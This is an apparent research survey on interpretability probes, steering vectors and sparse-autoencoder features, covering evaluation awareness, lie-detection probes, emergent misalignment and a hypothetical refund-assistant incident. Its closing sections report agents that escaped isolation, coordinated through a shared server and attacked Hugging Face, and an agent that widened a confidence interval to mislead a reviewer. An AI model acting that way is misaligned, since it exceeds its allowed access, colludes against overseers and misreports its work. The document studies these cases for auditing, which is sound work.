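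Sometimes the best baseline for a probe is a classifier that never sees the activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicts which instruction a model will follow when instructions conflict. A classifier given only the type of constraint, the writing styles and the direction of the conflict reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best activation probe reached 0.97, which is 17 points above that baseline and 47 points above guessing.

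A probe can have high selectivity and still have the wrong label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong. Suppose that every honest answer in the training texts also follows the user's instruction, and every dishonest one violates it. A probe that detects only obedience then predicts the honesty labels perfectly. It fails on shuffled labels, because shuffling also breaks their link with obedience, so its selectivity is high. In the same way, a probe that detects hospital markings but is labeled "lung opacity" would have high selectivity.

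### How the wording of a contrast sets the direction

Several research groups have looked for a direction that represents whether a model recognises a test, since evaluations are less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. They usually subtract the average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much the wording of these prompts matters. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Each pair gives one direction per layer. The score for a model is the furthest the direction's AUROC gets from 0.5 in any layer, measured on 400 separate prompts.

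In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whether larger models appeared better at recognising tests depended on the wording. With one evaluation wording held fixed, the correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.02 to −0.82 as the ordinary-use wording changed. Of the 36 pairs of wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël's range of correlations includes both.

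A correlation over four models is normally very noisy. Noël scored the directions on two separate halves of the 400 prompts, and the trends for the 36 pairs agreed closely (reliability 0.874). Chance differences between the scoring prompts therefore don't explain the trends, but four other models might still show different ones. Two other model families also gave correlations of both signs, so the general conclusion is more convincing than any single trend.

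Replacing the counterexamples changed the directions, just as it changes concept vectors in the subtraction formula. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.375. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to what all 36 pairs have in common, 39.9% to the evaluation wording and 31.5% to the ordinary-use wording.

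The average follows from these shares. Two directions that have neither wording in common should have a cosine of about 0.27, two with the same evaluation wording about 0.67, and two with the same ordinary-use wording about 0.59. Each direction can be compared with 35 others, of which 25 share neither wording, 5 share the evaluation wording and 5 share the ordinary-use wording, which gives an average of 0.375. Two investigators who chose both wordings independently would get directions with a cosine of about 0.27, or about 74 degrees apart, which is still much closer than random directions would be.

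Adding task texts would not help much, because the direction from a single text already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. The 1/N result of Wenkmann and Garreau concerns variation between samples, which is negligible here. That small variation depends on keeping the texts identical across the contrast. In an earlier study, where the form of the prompts varied from item to item, the same measurement with one item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

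Noël also estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.018 for a design with one pair of wordings. It would rise to 0.021 with unlimited task texts and to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. Unstated implementation details, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, while the model accounted for 0.8%. These percentages come from small models and from wordings that Noël wrote, and more similar wordings would have produced less variation. But published descriptions give no rule for choosing the wording, so it is hard to say how widely the wordings should vary.

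The format of the prompts can cause the same problem. In the set Noël used to score the directions, the test examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A direction designed to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) similarly finds that linear probes on one model may respond to the layout of benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a paired training set that breaks the link between format and context does recover a signal for context. The concept may therefore be present even if the usual contrast picks out something else.

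### Probes for lying

Deception probes provide the clearest test of which choices matter, because researchers have trained so many versions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that places the same true statement after two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The probe is trained to tell the two cases apart, without the last five tokens of the statement so that it can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the set of statements, the layer and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained.

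| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The shares depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including the earliest layers would probably have raised the share for layers. Even so, the statements mattered strikingly little, which agrees with Noël's finding about task texts. When both sides of a contrast contain the same text, the text cancels in the subtraction and the instructions define the concept.

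No pair of instructions worked best for every kind of deception. On a dataset in which a model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the probe with the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the default probe reached 0.689, the best single probe 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset 0.797. The 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers used the test results to choose the probe for each dataset.

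When the researchers trained and tested a probe on examples from the same dataset, its accuracy was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. We can't tell from the accuracy alone whether each dataset contains a clear signal for deception that the instructions miss or shortcuts that a probe can learn.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The resulting dataset has 8,916 answers. A probe could separate the true answers from the false ones just by detecting the role in the instructions, so the researchers also placed both answers after the role-play instructions.

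They then built three tests in which the false answer, rather than the true one, has a property that usually accompanies truth. In the compliance test, for example, the model must add two numbers and write the sum in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones, so the true answer breaks the instruction. In another test, the false answer is the more likely continuation of the text, and in the third, it agrees with what the model's assigned character privately thinks.

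The table shows the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the role-play instructions | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
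| stories in which a character may deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| true and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| new probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the probes look useful in the first column. In the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes score below chance, and the remaining one ranks the answers in the wrong order on other tests.

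For example, suppose one activation in a layer is 1 when an answer is true, and another is 2 when an answer obeys the instruction. In ordinary training data, true answers average $(1, 2)$ and false answers average $(0, 0)$, so the direction is $(1, 2)$. In the brackets test, the true answer has activations $(1, 0)$ and scores 1, while the false answer has activations $(0, 2)$ and scores 4.

If half of the training examples instead pair truth with disobedience, both groups average 1 on the second activation and the direction becomes $(1, 0)$. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar for their new probe. They trained it on simple true and false statements plus yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, which made up a third of the examples. In the toy layer, with only a third of such examples, the difference of averages would be $(1, 0.67)$ and would still fail the test.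 A linear classifier can do better, because a direction that relies heavily on obedience misclassifies some of the training examples. Pahde and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the difference of averages gave the truer direction.

The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since its training data were designed for that problem. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but reached only 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play instructions.

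Varied training texts help with other shortcuts too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained only on neutral contrasting texts fail after trivial style changes, but that adding four writing styles to the training texts lets them work on unseen styles. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some early truth probes failed on negated statements, which suggests they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

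There is also evidence of a common signal. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on one way of lying in one type of model detected another way of lying in a different type. However, the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and lied because the researchers instructed them to, and transfer between model types was more fragile in a controlled test. The result is compatible with the failures above if lying on instruction produces a similar signal in many models but other kinds of deception do not.

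### Different directions with similar effects

A steering vector changes a model's output directly, so researchers can use it to test whether a direction affects behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors from questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour being studied. They averaged the difference between the activations at the two answer letters, added multiples of this average to the model's activations, and measured how much the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour changed. They did this for 40 datasets and two models.

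The change plays the same role as the derivative in TCAV, except that the researchers take a finite step. On several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. The corresponding TCAV score would be close to 0.5 even if the average change were positive.

Many vectors also worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter, which differed between datasets, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that A and B each represented the behaviour equally often. Balancing the examples removes the letter from the average difference, but it can't ensure that the model responds equally to the vector when the desired answer is A and when it is B.

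Steering vectors often still worked when the prompt changed. Across the 40 datasets, the strength of the effect with ordinary prompts correlated with its strength under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama-2-7b and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b). Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the dataset. Each dataset covers a single behaviour, so the cause could be the dataset's wording, or some behaviours could be easier to steer in any model.

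In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) varied the wording while keeping the behaviours fixed, using seven types of prompt and 36 datasets. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but had similar overall effects, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. So two vectors can both be useful even if their cosine similarity is low. Steering was also more reliable when the differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions, which an investigator can check before steering.

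Probe directions can also differ between related models and still work. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on two successors of the original model, although further training had rotated the direction by up to 35 degrees. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes across the training stages of the Olmo models. The later stages had almost the same direction as each other, with a cosine of at least 0.998, but their cosine with the initial model was 0.72 or 0.83, depending on model size. In Noël's experiments, changing the wording within one model rotated the direction more, by about 68 degrees on average.

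Vectors for related behaviours seem to agree in some cases and not in others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained a vector for each of four kinds of cue in the prompt. In one model, three of the vectors had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another, but the fourth was unrelated to them. An investigator who trained on only one cue would not know whether the vector represented unfaithful reasoning in general or only the model's response to that cue.

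### Features from sparse autoencoders

Features might avoid some of these problems, because researchers find them without choosing a contrast. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, the researchers trained a probe on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with ordinary probes trained on the full activations, in settings where training examples were few, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

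The features brought no consistent advantage. With plenty of data, a researcher who chose the best method on validation examples would have picked the features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result would have been slightly worse than without them. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding the features did not improve the average result, and ordinary logistic regression generalised better to texts of a different kind.

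One failure closely resembles the change of label between ADE20k and Pascal. A feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English words and inactive on the French ones. Someone who tested the feature only on English texts could label it "living room" without discovering that it depends on the language.

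Automatic labels were sometimes wrong even for the original texts. One feature distinguished places in Italy from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps many of the texts that activated it most were lists of Italian authors. The label would then describe those texts but not what the feature detects, much as "crosswalk" did for a unit that responds to horizontal lines.

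The features did reveal a flaw in one dataset, where the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. Because of this, a feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut without the autoencoder by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it was most active. This check works for any probe and is similar to sorting striped photographs by a vector for chief executives.

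The labels may also be wrong. Three language models classified 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. Some of these differences must be the models' errors, but many of the sentences that Kantamneni and colleagues inspected were labelled grammatical when they were clearly ungrammatical. Low probe accuracy can therefore reflect bad labels, as it can for the concept "toilet".

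### Where the comparison breaks down

Broden has labels for individual pixels, so researchers can count both a unit's false alarms and its misses. Nobody has labelled a comparable collection of texts for lies, awareness of being tested and hundreds of other concepts. Researchers therefore often judge a feature's label by the texts that activate the feature most. This shows whether the label fits those texts, but not how often the feature misses the concept elsewhere. They also rarely know how common a concept is in the texts where they will use a probe.

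The missing base rates matter in practice. The study of harmful requests found that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 500 only sound harmful. At those rates, a probe that catches all 100 harmful requests would also flag 145 to 210 of the harmless ones, so most of its warnings would be false. The study also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another.

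Language models have activations at every token, so an investigator also has to choose where to look. Unlike the content of an image, the content of a text builds up from left to right. At the first word of an answer, the activations may reflect an intention to lie, and at the last they may reflect whether the sentence is false. In the experiments of Natarajan and colleagues, the choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variation, but those probes all used similar short statements. Kantamneni and colleagues compared features with an ordinary probe on the last token. Features from the last token outperformed the probe on 2.2% of tasks, and features that used the maximum over all tokens outperformed it on 19.6%. When the ordinary probe could also use all tokens, features outperformed it on 8.7%.

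Linear classifiers can fit arbitrary labels in language models as well as in vision models. A classifier that takes 3,000 activations as input can fit any labels on up to 3,001 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way, and many probing datasets are smaller than that. Testing on held-out examples reveals memorised labels, as it does for concept vectors, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut that also works on those examples. Such shortcuts can arise in language models because the training and test examples often come from the same prompt template.

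Unlike "bus", "lie" has no agreed meaning. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently answers as a helpful assistant, so a flat-earther character who says that the Earth is flat is lying. Under a definition based on the character's own views, the same answer would be honest, and a probe that failed their test might pass. Natarajan and colleagues used a list of 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and found that probes for different types succeed on different datasets. Two deception probes may therefore disagree because they detect different things that can both reasonably be called deception.

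Language models also make some checks much easier. Changing one sentence of a prompt takes a few seconds, whereas editing a photograph usually requires an image generator, which may introduce its own errors. Noël could test 36 wordings on identical tasks, and von Klinski and colleagues could put a true and a false answer after the same instructions. Steering then tests whether the direction affects the output.

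Such edits control the exact wording of a prompt but can change more than one aspect of its meaning. An instruction to lie also changes which answer obeys the user and which answer is more likely, so a single pair of prompts can't separate these effects. Investigators need more prompts that vary them independently, as in the brackets test. Even then, the prompts may not resemble real use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations, which are rare in the short contrasting prompts used to train most probes.

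## Using concept probes to investigate a language-model incident

When a deployed language model does something it should not, an investigator can read the transcripts and, with access to the model, look inside it for a cause. A claim such as "the assistant gave in because it registered the user's urgency" names an internal concept, so it depends on the same kinds of choices as a unit label or a TCAV score. The following case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

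### A support assistant that grants too many refunds

An online shop uses a language model to answer customers. The model's instructions forbid refunds after 30 days, but it grants 40% of late requests. Many of the customers who got a late refund wrote that they needed the money quickly, so the investigator suspects that urgency makes the model more likely to grant one. Before training a probe, the investigator writes down the competing explanations and what each one predicts.

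| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| the customer sounds urgent | a calm rewrite of the same request gets fewer refunds |
| the model misjudges the date | most wrong refunds fall just after day 30 |
| long chats push the instructions out of focus | the refund rate rises with the length of the chat |
| the customer claims that an employee promised the refund | deleting that sentence lowers the rate, whatever the tone |
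| the model agrees to most requests | requests for other forbidden favours also succeed |

The investigator can test all five without looking inside the model, by editing chats or counting outcomes. A probe becomes useful when an edit can't isolate the concept, or when the investigator wants to know what the model represented internally rather than what the customer wrote. The list of suspects should also include things that seem irrelevant, such as the customer's language or the web form the message came from, because a list based on a few memorable chats will miss them.

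The first probe is trained on urgent customer messages, with random web text as counterexamples. It separates the incident chats from web text with an AUROC of 0.97, but from ordinary support chats with an AUROC of only 0.61. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the incident chats average 2.7 standard deviations above the web text but only 0.4 above the ordinary chats, which puts the ordinary chats 85% of the way from web text to the incident chats. The probe has therefore mostly learned to recognize support chats.

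These two numbers could also arise if most of the shop's customers are in a hurry, because even a perfect urgency probe would then give ordinary chats a high score. To check this, the investigator asks people to rate ordinary chats as urgent or calm, without telling them how each chat ended, and compares the probe's scores with their ratings. Suppose the probe's AUROC against these ratings is 0.58. The label "urgency" is then wrong. If the AUROC had been 0.95, the label would have been right, but the explanation would have been weaker because urgent customers would be common in both groups.

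Better counterexamples are late refund requests that the assistant correctly refused, taken from the same traffic and the same weeks as the incident. They have the same shop vocabulary and layout as the incident chats. To look for what distinguishes the two groups, the investigator should record the activations before the assistant starts its answer, because a probe on later tokens could separate the groups just by detecting the decision.

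The wording of the training prompts strongly affects a language-model probe, so the investigation needs more than one prompt set. One person writes pairs of refund requests that differ only in their urgent phrases. A second person, who has not seen those pairs, collects real chats that raters judged urgent or calm. The investigator trains a probe on each set and tests it on the other. This cross-test is more informative than the cosine between the two probes' directions, but the cosine matters for the intervention. If the cosine is 0.3, removing one direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.3^2}$, or 95%, of the other's length.

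As a control, the investigator gives each customer a fixed random label and retrains the probe on these labels. The probe can predict them on new chats only by recognising customers who wrote more than once. If it does, the real probe may also be recognising customers, and the investigator has to put all of a customer's chats in either the training data or the test data.

Resampling should also draw whole customers rather than single tokens or chats. With 200 incident chats and 1,000 ordinary ones, all from different customers, an AUROC of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between the groups is probably real, although small. Resampling the chats leaves the prompt sets unchanged, so the second prompt set is still needed.

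Next comes the intervention. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the investigator replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and runs the late requests again.

| Direction removed | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| none | 40% |
| "urgency" | 38% |
| a random direction | 39% |

With 1,000 requests per row, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these three rates are statistically indistinguishable. Detecting a true one-point difference with 80% probability would take about 37,000 independent requests per row. Collecting that many isn't worthwhile, because an effect of one or two points could not explain a rate of 40%.

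A single random direction is also a poor comparison. The investigator should remove a hundred of them, one at a time, and see where 38% falls among the results. Even this comparison is lenient, because in a layer with 4,000 activations a random direction carries on average 1/4,000 of the variance, so removing it hardly disturbs the model. A stricter control is a direction that carries about as much variance as the urgency direction and was learned in the same way, but for an unrelated concept, such as whether the customer mentions a colour. In this case the urgency direction already fails the lenient comparison.

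The result is evidence against this direction in this layer being the cause, but urgency could still be the cause, since the model could represent it along other directions. The intervention may also not work at all. Removing a direction that should matter, such as one for "this request is late", would test whether it works. The calm rewrite from the table tests the effect of urgency without relying on any probe.

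The write-up should give both AUROCs, not just 0.97, along with the prompt sets, the layer and tokens, the source of the counterexamples, the rejected hypotheses and the number of probes the investigator trained. The number of probes matters because a useless probe can pass a test by luck. If 20 independent useless probes each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

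### Cues that nobody suspects

A probe can test for urgency only if someone thinks of urgency first. The closest evidence on what happens when no one thinks of the relevant concept comes from vision models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, in a task of estimating bone age, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.

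To check that each model used its cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, then measured the percentage that moved to the class associated with the cue. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. The experiments therefore compare clear cases, and partial reliance would probably be harder to find.

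When the cue was among the tested concepts, TCAV distinguished models that relied on it from normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but struggled with the blur. When only the clinical concepts were available, a statistical test found no difference between the two kinds of model in their scores. This is weak evidence that there is no difference, especially if the concept list is short. But the result is plausible, since a model can learn a shortcut for tagged images and still treat untagged ones much as before. TCAV also gave few false alarms about reliance on a cue in the normal models.

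Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers. SmoothGrad marks the important pixels of an image, and influence functions list the training images that mattered most for a prediction.

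| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: model with cue | Warned: normal model | Warned: model with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only warned participants with TCAV rejected the bad model, and the researchers conclude that an explanation helps if the user already knows what to look for. The evidence for this is weaker than the test results imply. With TCAV, the bad model scored one point below the normal one whether or not people had been warned, so the warning may have just made them more critical of both models. A one-point difference also appears where it makes no sense, with warned participants who saw no explanation preferring the bad model.

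*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect a cue that the user does not suspect. It proposes a score for comparing different types of methods on this task.

A concept probe can test a concept that the refund investigator has already named, but the investigator needs other ways to find candidates. Sorting ordinary traffic by the "urgency" probe's score and reading the top chats might have shown that the probe was responding to order numbers. The investigator could also compare the model with a version that does not misbehave, across many features that nobody chose for their meaning.

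### Features that changed when a model went wrong

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made such a comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately misaligned. They studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and narrowed these down in steps.

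1. They ran 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers through GPT-4o before and after the extra training, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose. They averaged the rise over nine models, each trained on a different set of bad answers.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers, with at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these directions from the spoiled models reduced their misalignment.
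4. They read the texts that activated the 10 features most, partly with the help of another language model, and named them.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others concerned sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Few people would have thought to test for sarcastic bad advice in a model trained on insecure code. The method found that feature because it steered the model with all 1,000 candidates, regardless of what they seemed to mean.

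The counterexamples were also well chosen. Wang and colleagues gave other copies of the model similar training on correct answers to similar questions from the same fields, so a feature that rises after any extra training would have risen in these copies too. The change in the "toxic persona" feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

The researchers used the same 44 prompts to rank the features and to measure their effect, which makes the selected features look somewhat stronger than they are. They partly checked this by repeating the ranking with only the texts used for the extra training, and the toxic feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. They do not know how to do the third step without prompts that elicit the behaviour, which an investigator of a rare failure may not have.

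The features' names are less certain than their effects, because the names rest mainly on the texts that activate each feature most. The name "toxic persona" has some independent support, because that feature also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that ask the model to play a character. But steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, so the feature might represent a tone rather than a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a test meant to separate persona from style. It extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and pairs each intervention with a matched random control. It also criticises a related study for reporting cosine similarities without a baseline.

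The choice of features to steer affects what researchers can find. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that rose and fell most after harmful training. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned, for example, conversation structure or particular tokens. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell. The study then used this classification to choose about 30 features per model for steering. It deserves credit for reporting the unpromising majority. But if the 30 came only from the meaningful categories, the steering could not show whether a formatting feature had an equally large effect. Testing only meaningful concepts would miss a vision model's reliance on a hospital tag in the same way.

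Wang and colleagues also propose using the toxic feature as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. In their mixtures, misalignment appeared with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The increased activity could be an early sign of trouble, or the feature could respond to bad data even when there is too little to do harm. Another result favours the first explanation. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same misalignment test but showed more deception on others.

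They acknowledge that their case was easy to audit because the behaviour was already known, a grading model could detect it, and they could compare the model immediately before and after a short period of training. A real incident may lack all of these advantages.

### The reports on the Hugging Face attack

A real incident was investigated in detail in 2026. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents (language models that act on a computer) try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared package server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

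The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a third investigator from Redwood Research. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They relied on this text and did not use probes or features. They could not have used them on the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and METR could not query it.

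METR reports that OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, and later supplied 1,196 that matched a plain search for the message board's address. To check what was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An investigator who selects chats for a probe could run the same check.

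But every agent in the second, larger collection had used the board. This is enough to describe what the participants did, but not to find out why they joined when tens of thousands of other agents did not, because the collection has no non-participants for comparison. METR also mentions a rival explanation that it did not test and that was outside the agreed scope. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

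OpenAI's technical report includes the kind of comparison that METR's account lacks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning budget also joined more often. These figures are good evidence that impossible tasks and long runs contributed, but the two are hard to separate because agents on impossible tasks presumably also ran for longer.

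The report's root-cause section draws on evaluation transcripts, training records and reviews of the models' written reasoning, and uses no probes or features. OpenAI did intervene on the prompt. In preliminary experiments, agents given the instructions and software of its commercial products attempted to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. This effect is far larger than the one the refund investigator found, but the intervention changed many things at once, so it is better evidence of how to reduce the behaviour than of what caused it.

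The reviews covered millions of runs and showed that some kinds of cheating, and of probing the surrounding infrastructure, had increased during training. After the incident, OpenAI knew what to look for, like the TCAV users who had been warned of the cue, and had improved its searches for similar behaviour. It now plans separate audits for failures that its existing tests don't cover.

Analysing transcripts has its own measurement problems. METR's investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They report that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the transcript they were reading. In one search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the classifier returned 10 hits, of which three to six were genuine. The investigators' private report included over 100 excerpts of the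 agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they had to paraphrase others. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, points out that OpenAI's own report contains almost none.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking Hugging Face, so it should continue. A probe might help determine whether the peers' attacks were really what made it continue. Someone with access to the model could run the saved transcripts through it again and record the activations. The counterexamples would have to come from agents that had the same unsolved tasks and the same budget but never joined the board. If they came from ordinary web text, almost any probe could separate the two sets by formatting alone, because nearly every message on the board began with "zz" and consisted of capitals and underscores.

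In July 2026, before this investigation began, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents. One is whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Only OpenAI has published an answer to that question in the Hugging Face case.

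Developers seem to combine transcripts with interpretability evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) cites a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, in which Anthropic describes an agent that had cheated on a task. The agent widened a confidence interval so that its result would "look plausible" to a human reviewer, and the card apparently adds interpretability evidence to the transcript. The two kinds of evidence could fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. How much stronger depends on the texts used to name the internal feature. If they were all examples of cheating, the feature might respond to any mention of a reviewer, and the first counterexamples to try would be honest agents that discuss their reviewers.
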